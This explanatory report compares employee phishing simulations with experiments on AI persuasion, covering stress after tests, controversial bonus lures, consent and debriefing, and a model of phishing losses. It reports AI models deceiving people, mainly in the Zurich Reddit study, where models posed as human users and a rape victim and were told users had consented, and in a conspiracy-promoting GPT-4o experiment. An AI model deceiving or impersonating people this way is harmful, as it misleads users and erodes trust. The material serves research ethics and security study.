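| Quiz with paid persuaders, 2025 | Their partner might be an AI and might mislead them | Answers that earned money | 54 questions | Human persuaders and no persuader |
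| Debaters and fundraisers, 2026 | Nobody said whether their partner was human | Donation | Ten policies and one charity | Human persuaders and a neutral chat |

The link-clicking test most resembles a phishing simulation in what participants believed and did, but its comparison is the weakest. The quiz has the best comparison, although its warning that a partner might not be helpful probably made participants warier than ordinary users.

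Persuasion varies between topics, as click rates vary between phishing lures. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies. A test on only one policy would probably have shown correctly that the AI was more persuasive, but its estimate of the margin could have been badly wrong. The study with 707 issues has much less of this problem, though all of its issues were political.

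Participants in all of these experiments had chosen to take part in a paid online study, and they gave the persuader far more attention than most people give an unexpected message. In the contest with human persuaders, conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, although participants could leave after two exchanges. Suppose one person in 50 would talk that long to a chatbot that approached them online. A shift of 14 points among those who talked would then average less than 0.3 points across everyone approached. Persuasion researchers usually report the shift among those who talked, which may be the more relevant figure for someone who already asks a chatbot for advice every day.

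### What controlled conversations do better

Random assignment is easier in a chat experiment than in a workplace, where spam filters can block one group's messages, scanners can add false clicks and colleagues can warn each other. Researchers can also change one feature of the persuader and keep the rest the same. For example, they learned more about why the AI wins by slowing it down than they could have by comparing finished emails.

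A full transcript records every claim, objection and answer, whereas the click log from a phishing simulation records only that someone clicked, so researchers have to guess or ask why. Other researchers can later use the transcripts to count tactics or check facts that the original researchers ignored. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the contest with human persuaders, released only 24 example conversations because the transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Google DeepMind has released the materials for repeating its experiments.

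The possible harm is also small and easy to undo. Participants cannot lose their savings on an invented fund, and those in Google DeepMind's tests had to pass a quiz on the debriefing before they could leave. But limiting the harm in this way also keeps researchers from observing what people do when their own money, health or job is at stake. King acknowledges that behaviour in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

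## Surveys and incidents: what being deceived does to employees

Unlike participants in AI persuasion experiments, most employees who receive a simulated phishing email have not agreed to take part in a study, and their own employer is deceiving them. For years researchers rarely asked how employees felt about this. Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Employees’ Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations* that the subject had received "little to no attention".

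### Stress after a click

In January 2023, a manufacturing company sent each of its more than 16,000 employees one of three fake phishing emails, without announcing the exercise. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) measured employees' stress and confidence immediately afterwards. Of the employees, 26.8% clicked and 18.0% reported the email with a button in their email program. Those who clicked saw a page that revealed the test and invited them to fill in a questionnaire, and those who reported the email saw a congratulatory message with the same invitation. In total, 309 clickers and 99 reporters completed the questionnaire.

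| Question | Scale | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress right now | 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day | 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Change in stress since before clicking or reporting | Five steps, with 0 for no change | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Confidence in recognising phishing | 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |
| Effectiveness of simulations | 1 to 5 | 3.93 | 4.22 |

The clickers were two points more stressed than the reporters, but most of this gap seems to come from the reporters, who were 1.4 points calmer than on their average working day. The congratulations may have pleased them, or people may report more emails on quiet days. The clickers were about as stressed as on an average working day, although Schöps and colleagues conclude that the simulation raised the stress of those who fell for it.

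Answers to the question about change are better evidence that clicking caused some stress, though the average increase was small. Clickers rose by a quarter of a step on a scale where one full step meant "slightly more stressed than before".

The evidence that clicking lowered confidence is weaker, because nobody measured confidence beforehand. People who were already unsure of themselves may have been more likely to click. However, 18 of 196 clickers described losing confidence in written comments, so the test probably had this effect on some people. A person who has just been fooled may be right to feel less sure, and two employees in follow-up interviews saw this as a benefit. But someone who decides they cannot recognise phishing may stop trying.

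Being deceived may not feel unpleasant until the person finds out. Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026), in *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, observed and interviewed 41 people during a simulated attack. Those who fell for it treated the email as a problem to solve and felt good when they handed over their data. Those who detected it also felt good, and more confident. If employees react the same way, much of their distress comes from learning that they failed, and the employer chooses how to tell them.

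### What employees told interviewers

All 21 employees whom Schöps and colleagues interviewed saw the simulated phishing campaign as positive, and 11 wanted simulated emails more often. Five mentioned stress, and four had been angry after clicking. Another employee thought it unfair to receive the email on the first day back from the Christmas holidays. In the questionnaire, 84% of the 268 people who wrote usable comments called the campaign effective, but one person who had clicked wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company".

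The 25 employees interviewed for the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues were also mostly positive, although 20 of them had given login details to at least two of the three fake websites. Some were relieved to have made the mistake in a test, while a minority were upset. The company had run simulations for years, so its staff were used to them. When it told all 4,554 participants about the study and let them withdraw their data, only 14 did. This suggests that few felt strongly enough to object, but withdrawing meant replying to an email that many may not have read.

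Some interviewees mistook at least one of the test emails for a real attack and thought the training page was a security feature protecting them. One person who had failed two tests was sure they had never received a real phishing email at work. Approval from people who believe the company has just protected them from an attack is poor evidence that they accept being tested.

Employees in other surveys also approved of simulated phishing. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), staff of a small firm rated it the most effective of several awareness measures. KnowBe4's *Breaking the Stigma* reports that 90% of employees in an international survey found simulations useful, but KnowBe4 sells them.

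### Trust and willingness to report

Critics fear that simulations make employees distrust their employer and report fewer real attacks. CREST, a British centre for security research, noted in 2020 that some of these claims had not been directly tested. The evidence since then is mixed. In Lain and colleagues' earlier 15-month study, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate. According to *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, some people in a 2023 deception study by Verena Distler reacted to a simulated phishing email with shame and inaction. An employee who is too ashamed to tell the security team about clicking a link in a real phishing email gives the attacker more time.

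Simulations may also discourage people from warning each other. Eight of the people Schöps and colleagues interviewed thought employees should not discuss a campaign while it was running, because discussing it would spoil the test. An employee who follows this rule but cannot tell a test from an attack might not warn colleagues about a real attack.

Rewards may not make up for lost goodwill. Lain and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but these employees did not report significantly more than the others. Several interviewees said they reported emails because it was their duty.

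### Four emails that caused an outcry

In September 2020, the American newspaper company Tribune Publishing sent its staff a phishing test that announced bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, made possible by the success of "ongoing efforts to cut our costs". CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus* reports that the company had cut pay, put reporters on unpaid leave and closed newsrooms that year. One reporter demanded that it "fire everyone involved". The company apologised and called the topic "misleading and insensitive", but said that it had fallen victim to such attacks before and that criminals regularly use this language. In a letter published by their union, NewsGuild (2020), staff called the email "utterly heartless" and the apology "far from sufficient".

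That December, the internet company GoDaddy sent its employees a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus. It had already told them that there would be no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*. About 500 people clicked. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that they received another email two days later saying they had failed the test and had to retake their security training. GoDaddy apologised, saying in a statement carried by Gadgets 360 that the test had mimicked real attacks but that the company needed to "be more sensitive to our employees".

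In April 2021, the British rail company West Midlands Trains sent staff a test email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and promised a one-off payment. Those who clicked learned that it was a test. The email went to around 2,500 people according to the union TSSA's statement, *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains*, but to more than 400 according to Gahir (2021), in *Cynical and shocking*, a report for ITV. A union official told ITV that the false recognition had hurt members more than the loss of the money. The union wanted an apology and a real bonus. The company defended the email in the BBC's *West Midlands Railway sent staff fake bonus email in cyber-security test*, saying it used the language of real criminals "but without the damaging consequences".

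On a Sunday morning in August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent staff a simulated phishing email claiming that an employee back from South Africa had Ebola. The campus health centre had to publish a denial the same day, titled *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024). The next day the university's head of information security apologised for causing "unnecessary panic" and for potentially undermining trust in public health messages, according to Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site. He also acknowledged that the email had spread harmful information about South Africa.

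Alicia Riley, a public health researcher at the university, believed the email at first. She checked with colleagues and reported it, and the reply began with "Good news". She asked what kind of "sick joke" this was. Riley would count as a success in a phishing simulation, but the email upset her. An employee who read the subject line and never clicked would have been worse off in one respect, because they would not have seen the landing page, which could have told them that the outbreak was invented.

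### Realism and distress

Security teams have a good reason to use upsetting lures, because criminals use them. In April 2022, Oregon Health & Science University sent its staff a phishing test that offered up to $7,500 in pandemic hardship assistance. According to AP (2022), the university had copied the wording from a real phishing email so that nobody else would fall for it. In its apology, the university called the real scam "insensitive and exploitive" and admitted that its own test "felt the same way". In *OHSU falsely promises $7,500 to workers in phishing exercise* (Ehrlich, 2022), Natasha Swartz, a nurse at the university, called the email "tone-deaf" after two years of extra work and loss. Hughey (2024) told staff in Santa Cruz, in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, that the Ebola email was also based on a real incident.

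The Oregon case shows that offers of money in general can be realistic bait, although IT-Online, reporting on KnowBe4's survey, describes false promises of pay increases as unrealistic. A company that never tests such lures will not know how its staff respond to them.

Security teams also defend simulations by pointing to the damage that real phishing does. In one series of attacks, criminals took over more than 300 email accounts in Santa Cruz, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students*. Such damage may seem much worse than a disappointing test email, but it justifies the test only if the test prevents some of it. In most of the trials, simulations had modest or short-lived effects on later clicking.

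The critics' best argument is that protecting staff from a known scam does not require deceiving them. The Oregon university could have shown everyone the real email with a warning. This would have reached people who had not yet clicked, without raising anyone's hopes. Deception is necessary only to measure how many people would have been fooled.

A security team can measure a click rate by deceiving only a sample of employees. If 10% of staff would click, a random sample of 400 gives the rate to within about three percentage points. At a company with 16,000 employees, this would spare 97.5% of them. Comparing several lures takes more people, but a team testing one especially upsetting lure has no statistical reason to send it to the whole workforce.

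A lure can also be effective without being cruel. The two strongest lures at the San Diego hospital were about vacation policy and the dress code. Tóth and colleagues included a fake Halloween raffle among their lures, which appeals to the hope of winning something rather than to worries about paying the rent. These lures can test whether staff check tempting emails before clicking, but not how someone in financial trouble would respond to an offer of help, a response that a real attacker may be counting on.

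Some realistic attacks are too disruptive to simulate. During their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues planned a simulated fraud email from someone posing as the chief executive, but the company cancelled it after it caused confusion.

### What people find unacceptable

To measure how much a promise of money matters, Schwab and colleagues asked 793 British residents in July 2023 to imagine reviewing a draft phishing simulation for their company and to rate it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). The researchers randomly varied whether employees had consented, whether the email promised a pay rise, and what happened to people who clicked.

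A promise of money lowered the rating by 0.47 points. Interviewing employees who clicked lowered it by 1.64 points and dismissing them lowered it by 3.37, while compulsory training made no significant difference. Prior consent raised it by 0.90 points. Many ratings were at the two ends of the scale, so few people gave a rating near the average of 5.39.

Money may have had a smaller effect here than the anger at Tribune and GoDaddy would suggest because the participants were judging a plan and had never believed they would get a bonus. The draft also did not say that the company had just cut their pay. The experiment is better evidence about punishment, which people can judge from a description, than about disappointment.

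Resentment could also distort the click rate if employees clicked on purpose. Few participants expected to do this. The average stated likelihood of clicking on a known test was 2.1 out of 10, and only 11 people gave protest as a reason. But people may not admit to it in a survey, and participants had little reason to protest against an imaginary employer.

### The people who did not answer

The surveys of real employees leave out most of the people tested.

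| Study | Invited | Took part | Not invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schöps and colleagues, questionnaire | 7,554 | 408 (5.4%) | The 55% of staff who neither clicked nor used the report button |
| Lain and colleagues, interviews | About 200 | 25 (about 12%) | Anyone who failed exactly one test |
| *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* | 93 | 21 (23%) | Nobody |

A small difference in willingness to answer can hide a lot of distress. Suppose that 10% of the 4,520 clickers at the manufacturing company were very upset, and that 2% of them answered the questionnaire, compared with 7.4% of the other clickers. About 9 of the 310 respondents, or 3%, would then be very upset people. Someone who has just clicked on a fake link has good reason to avoid the next link, and may not believe that their answers are anonymous. Very upset people could also be overrepresented, since angry people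 sometimes want to be heard.

Averages are also a poor measure of rare, severe reactions. One of the 196 clickers who commented felt worthless. If those 196 were typical, about 23 of the 4,520 clickers would have felt the same, but because this estimate is based on one case, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 125.

News reports have the opposite bias, because they quote the angriest people and leave out those who were not bothered. The surveys and the news reports also concern different lures. Schöps and colleagues' emails imitated ordinary company messages and Microsoft support, and Lain and colleagues' included a new time-tracking system and the renewal of building passes. The surveys therefore suggest that most employees who answer will tolerate routine tests, but they do not show that employees would tolerate a false bonus. Nor can we tell from the news reports how many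 staff at Tribune or GoDaddy were hurt.

A better study would randomly assign employees to receive an ordinary lure, a more emotional one or no email, and then survey all three groups about their work in general. The survey would include people who never noticed the test, and it would be sent separately from any notice that an employee had failed. Repeating the survey some months later would show whether any loss of trust lasted.

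### Measuring distress in AI persuasion tests

AI evaluators face the same conflict when they choose topics and tactics. A model that frightens people about their health may be a realistic threat, but testing it means frightening participants. Volunteers on a paid panel can leave more easily than employees, and they have no long relationship with the researchers that deception could damage.

Evaluators can also isolate the harm better than Schöps and colleagues could, because they decide at random who talks to the manipulative model. If they ask every participant about stress before and after the conversation, any difference between the groups in how much their stress changed comes from the conversation. They should follow up with people who quit halfway, since the most upset may be among them, and report severe reactions separately from the average.

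## Consent, debriefing and ethical review when the test requires deception

Deceiving people in a test can wrong them even if it upsets nobody, because they never agreed to take part. Researchers who study people normally need informed consent, which means describing the study and its risks and letting each person decide whether to join. Describing a phishing simulation in advance would tell people what to look out for.

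### The case for not asking

The argument for deceiving people without asking them is that asking changes the behaviour researchers want to observe, that the risk to each person is small, and that the results help protect people from criminals. American research rules make room for such cases. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, a guide to ethics in computer security research, list four conditions for waiving consent:

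- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- People receive further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

These rules do not apply to an organisation that receives no federal money for research on people, so many companies can phish their own staff without asking an ethics board.

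A study poses minimal risk if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. This standard favours phishing researchers, since everyone with an inbox receives real phishing. In 2007 The Honolulu Advertiser reported that about 30 students had complained about Indiana University's phishing experiments. Peter Finn, a member of the review board that approved the experiments, defended them as minimal risk. But students do not expect their own university to deceive them, and those who find out may trust its genuine emails less.

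Researchers don't yet know how much asking for consent changes people's behaviour. In *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research centre CAIDA, kc (2009) argued that they should measure this change before concluding that consent is impossible. People will probably act differently if they know they are being studied for the next hour, but they may not if the study lasts a year. kc also asked why underestimating the click rate would be a problem, since even the rate among wary people might be high enough to justify action.

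A test that underestimates the risk can still reveal a danger, but it can't show that a model is safe. If 30% of forewarned participants follow the model's bad advice, the developer has a problem, but if only 2% do, the developer still does not know how many unsuspecting users would.

### Autonomy, privacy and power at work

Dittrich and colleagues start from the principle that people have a right to decide what is in their own interests. Deceiving someone takes that decision away, even if it does them no other harm. Finn and Markus Jakobsson replied to this kind of objection in a 2007 article, which kc quotes at length, arguing that waiving consent does not violate a personal right and that nobody has an absolute right to know the truth. Both men were defending work they had been involved in, and Jakobsson had helped run the Indiana experiments. Their reply concerns what the regulations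 permit, and people may still reasonably object to being used in this way.

Finn and Jakobsson's main condition was that researchers keep any personal information secure. Personalised phishing makes this harder because researchers must collect information before the test begins. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues searched the web for material about each employee. Everything they found was public, but Dittrich and colleagues point out that public data may still need an ethics board's attention if it identifies individuals. The test can then produce a list of who clicked, which is more sensitive than the material collected beforehand.

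Consent also has to be voluntary, so people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. Few employees would feel free to turn down a request from their employer, so asking each of them might produce signatures without real consent. Employees would be better protected if their representatives approved the lures in advance and the employer promised not to punish anyone for clicking.

### What four studies did

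The review board at UC San Diego Health decided that analysing existing anonymised data was not human-subjects research. Under American rules, a person is a human subject if a researcher obtains data by interacting with them or obtains private information that identifies them. Ho and colleagues did neither, because the hospital had run the phishing programme itself as a quality improvement effort.

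The distinction between the hospital's programme and the analysis made no difference to the employees, some of whom clicked and saw only an error page with no explanation. Five of the paper's ten authors are affiliated with the hospital system. Dittrich and colleagues argue that reviewers should ask whether an activity could harm people, whether or not those people count as research subjects. That question applies to the hospital's programme as much as to the analysis.

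Czybik and colleagues made their test part of the university's staff training and planned it with the data protection office, the security team and the administration. Employees knew that an exercise was coming but could not refuse to take part.

Google DeepMind used paid volunteers and fictional charities. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used small stakes in place of larger ones. The debriefing consisted of a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz.

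Francia and colleagues avoided the problem by telling workers that every email was fake, but could then record only stated intentions.

### Anonymity or withdrawal

People who never consented have a strong claim to have their data deleted afterwards. Dittrich and colleagues note that ethics boards often make this a condition of waiving consent. Czybik and colleagues could not delete individuals' data in Braunschweig because they kept no record linking people to clicks. Such a record would have let people withdraw their data, but an employee's manager could also have seen it.

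A temporary record would ease this conflict. Each email could carry a random code, and the data protection officer could hold the list matching codes to names. The researchers would debrief everyone and allow two weeks for withdrawals, after which the officer would destroy the list. Management could still demand the list during those two weeks, so managers would have to promise in advance not to ask for it.

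Withdrawals can bias the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees click, and then 30% of those who clicked and 5% of the others withdraw. The remaining data contain 70 clicks from 925 people, a click rate of 7.6% instead of 10%. In practice the loss may be tiny, since almost nobody withdrew when Lain and colleagues offered the option in their 2024 study.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who did not know they were in a study. The team used r/ChangeMyView, a forum with 3.8 million members. Members post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

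The team had language models write replies and posted them from accounts that looked human. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three kinds of reply: generic ones, ones tailored to the person, and ones from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For the tailored replies, another model guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

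The researchers said they had read every reply before posting it to make sure it was harmless. But Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed an archive of 1,532 replies from 33 accounts and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity.

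Reddit's own defences stopped many of the accounts without uncovering the experiment. The team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit hid posts by 21 of them from other users, according to journalist Vivian Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

The AI reportedly changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users did. This comparison is weak because human users choose which posts to answer, and awarding a delta is a public gesture that may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The AI could also invent a life story to fit each argument, so its success does not show that it argued better.

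#### Discovery and response

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators, who were volunteers and had not run the study, told the members on 26 April. By then, some members had gone about five months without knowing that they had been arguing with a machine.

The researchers said that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also pointed out that members of the forum ask for arguments against their own views, but members had not asked for made-up experiences of rape.

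The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. The university first replied, in a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

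Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish. The university said the researchers made that decision themselves, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

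The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee recommended telling participants as much as possible and obeying Reddit's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. If that is right, the experiment ran outside the institution whose committee had reviewed it. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

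With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used. It does not show which replies were tailored using personal information, so other researchers cannot use it to check whether the tailoring made the AI more persuasive.

#### Would it have passed?

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst explained what she would have checked. The table applies her conditions to the experiment.

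| Hurst's condition | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| People face only the risks of daily life | Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably broke this condition |
| No other method can answer the question | Volunteers who had agreed to some deception could have answered much of it |
| The knowledge justifies the lack of consent | The subject matters, but the comparison with human users was weak |
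| People soon learn the truth and can withdraw their data | Members learned the truth 40 days after the moderators did |
| Whoever is responsible for the community agrees | The moderators heard about it only afterwards |

Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee approves a plan for AI-written messages without seeing the messages, so it should specify which identities and subjects the model may not use.

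The harm also went beyond the people who received replies. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Reviewers who consider only the risk to each participant would miss this harm.

### Why an employer's reasons do not carry over

An employer that phishes its staff has reasons for doing so that outside researchers lack. It runs the email system, suffers much of the harm from a successful attack, and can use the results to protect the people it deceived. Staff also know whom to complain to. The Zurich researchers had no duty to protect Reddit's users and no existing relationship with them, and they asked the moderators to keep their names secret.

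Even an employer's authority extends only to risks at work. A company could not, for example, cite network security to justify using a chatbot to change its employees' minds about farm subsidies.

On a forum, the moderators and the platform are closest to the employer's position. Dittrich and colleagues accept that a network's owner may sometimes consent for its customers when researchers cannot practicably ask each one. But the owner's interests may differ from those of its users. Facebook drew heavy criticism in 2014 for altering thousands of people's news feeds to study their moods, even though it controlled the platform. Researchers who want to test strangers online should therefore get the platform's permission, but that permission does not replace users' consent to anything riskier than daily life.

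### Between full consent and none

Participants can agree to be deceived without knowing how or when. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, guidance from the American university William & Mary, recommends mentioning deception in the consent form when possible. Such a form may make people too wary for the test to work.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a new chatbot. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

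The hidden arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, but one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved other participants' opinions by 0.36. Those participants had joined on the same terms, so the general warning had not made them immune to persuasion. The warning may have weakened the hidden arguments somewhat, but a larger reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people assigned to hear them never did.

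Unlike the Reddit users, these participants knew that they were talking to an AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants gave informed consent, but nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Researchers can therefore study both hidden persuasion and undisclosed AI with volunteers, but not how members of an existing community treat a supposed fellow member.

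Researchers who cannot ask each person for consent can announce a test without giving its date. Employees can then object, provided the employer lets them opt out before the test begins. Braunschweig's announcement came one week before the first email, so people were probably still on guard when it arrived. The Dutch studies suggest that the effect of reminders wears off within a month or two, so an announcement covering the next twelve months would distort most of the results less. People who opt out may differ from those who stay, so researchers should report how many opted out.

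Limiting the topics of a persuasion test protects people whom the researchers know nothing about. Researchers could exclude abuse, bereavement and medical emergencies, for example, and forbid the model to claim experience of them. However, they then cannot measure how a model would affect someone in a crisis, which may be what worries developers most. Developers can still test whether a model attempts such persuasion without a human target, as FAR.AI does.

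Stopping rules deal with harm that nobody predicted. Dittrich and colleagues advise researchers to prepare for the worst case in advance, including whom to notify, and note that an ethics board can halt a study after serious harm. A small pilot cannot replace monitoring throughout the study. If one participant in 500 reacts very badly, the chance of seeing no such reaction is 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰) among the first 100 participants and 5% among 1,500. Someone outside the research team should therefore watch for complaints and have the power to stop the study.

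### Whether debriefing works

Finn and Jakobsson questioned whether researchers should debrief people after a realistic phishing study, because if the email did no harm, learning about the deception might be the only thing that upsets them. kc objected that this amounts to deceiving people completely because they would mind being deceived. Dittrich and colleagues leave the decision to the ethics board, but note that debriefing can repair trust in researchers.

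Finn and Jakobsson's premise is plausible, since people who fall for a simulated attack often feel fine until they find out they were deceived. But researchers cannot guarantee that people will never find out, and hearing the truth from someone else may be worse. The argument is also weaker for AI persuasion than for phishing, where people can forget that they clicked on a fake password request. If a model misleads someone about a medicine, they may act on the false belief for years.

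A debriefing can correct false beliefs that a study has induced, at least for a while. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

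Costello and colleagues measured the effect of the debriefing in a single session, so the false beliefs could return later. Participants who had just learned of the deception may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The misleading conversations had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories that the model never mentioned, and rebutting specific claims might not correct those beliefs. Researchers could check by asking participants about the original theory and related ones a month later.

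The experiment also does not show whether admitting the deception would have been enough without the rebuttal. To find out, researchers could give a random half of the participants only the admission, measure their beliefs, and then give them the rebuttal. Google DeepMind's compulsory quiz checks that participants have understood the debriefing, but a person can pass it and still favour the fund the model recommended. Asking the original question again would show whether they do.

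Debriefing also has to reach everyone who saw the deceptive message, including people who did not click.

Debriefing cannot always correct false beliefs on the day of the experiment. After the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the researchers told participants whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them, and gave them the right answers. They could not give the answers to questions about future events, because the experiment took place on 10 February 2025 and they did not collect the outcomes until 24 February. For such questions, researchers can explain immediately that the persuader was arguing for an assigned side, and send the answers once they are known.

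## Observed attacks: from a click to actual harm

Researchers design their tests so that nobody loses savings or an account. In a real attack, a click is only an early step towards a loss, and the attacker can still fail at any later step. We therefore need evidence about the whole attack to find out whether AI makes phishing more harmful. Most of that evidence comes from security companies, police and AI developers.

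### From attempt to loss

Before a phishing email costs anyone money, a criminal has to send it, a filter has to let it through, and the recipient has to click and then enter a password or make a payment. Later defences also have to fail. The main one is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a physical key. The expected loss is the product of these steps:

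Expected loss = N × D × C × E × F × L

- N is the number of emails that attackers send.
- D is the share that get past filters.
- C is the click rate, as a share of emails delivered.
- E is the share of clickers who enter a working password or make a payment.
- F is the share of those cases in which later defences fail.
- L is the average loss when an attack succeeds.

D, C, E and F are conditional probabilities, so each applies only to cases that passed the previous step. An analyst therefore can't combine the click rate of one lure with the password rate of another. In Galiopoulos and colleagues' first comparison, for example, the supervisor email that drew more clicks got a smaller share of clickers to enter data.

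AI's effect on total losses also depends on uptake, the share of phishing emails that criminals write with AI. If uptake is u and AI multiplies an email's chance of causing a loss by m, total losses change by a factor of 1 + u × (m − 1), as long as the number of emails stays the same. For example, if uptake is 14% and AI doubles the chance of a loss, total losses rise by 14%.

### An illustration with invented figures

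Suppose criminals send a million emails and filters let 2% through. Of the 20,000 recipients, 5% click, and 40% of those enter a password. Later defences fail in 10% of these cases, so the criminals take over 40 accounts. The average loss per account is $5,000. The table shows how the results change when one or two of these factors change.

| Situation | Emails sent | Click rate (of emails delivered) | Later defences fail | Accounts taken over | Loss |
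|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 5% | 10% | 40 | $200,000 |
| Click rate doubles | 1 million | 10% | 10% | 80 | $400,000 |
| Five times as many emails | 5 million | 5% | 10% | 200 | $1,000,000 |
| Criminals find a way around MFA | 1 million | 5% | 50% | 200 | $1,000,000 |
| Better MFA | 1 million | 5% | 1% | 4 | $20,000 |
| Click rate doubles, better MFA | 1 million | 10% | 1% | 8 | $40,000 |

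With better MFA, losses fall by 80% even though twice as many people click.

Doubling any one factor doubles the loss, so the factors that can change most matter most. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate in Braunschweig and multiplied it by about 1.8 among people with public profiles. But at three cents per email, a criminal could send hundreds of times as many personalised emails as a person could write by hand. This increase in volume applies only to personalised phishing, since generic emails already cost almost nothing.

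The size of each loss can also change. Verizon (2026) reports that losses in cyber insurance claims rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to around $100,000 in 2024. These claims cover many kinds of attack, and much of the period came before criminals had chatbots.

An average over many emails is also the wrong measure for an attacker who needs only one way into a company. If 100 employees receive an email and each has an independent 5% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so doubling the click rate can hardly raise that chance. An attacker who writes only to the finance director would gain far more from a better email.

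### What simulations leave out

A phishing simulation measures C and sometimes E. The security team sets D close to 1 by exempting its emails from the filter. Nobody uses the passwords that people enter, so there is no F or L to measure. The team also decides how many emails to send, whereas a criminal sends as many as are profitable.

Even E is uncertain. At the Dutch ministry, about two thirds of the people in the comparison group who clicked also filled in the password field, though not necessarily with a real password. Among people who clicked in GPT-4's email about campus food, about one in twenty did so.

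Attackers can also adapt. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that they seem to use AI to test different wordings and keep those that get past defences and draw clicks. A company that averages its results over several lures may therefore underestimate attackers. An attacker who first tested all ten of UC San Diego Health's lures on a few people, then sent the best one to everyone else, would get more than twice the average click rate.

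### Attack volume and later defences

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). That is about 84 million a day, or roughly 1.6% of the 5.2 billion emails Microsoft (2026) screens on an average day. The share in inboxes must be much lower, because filters remove most phishing before anyone sees it.

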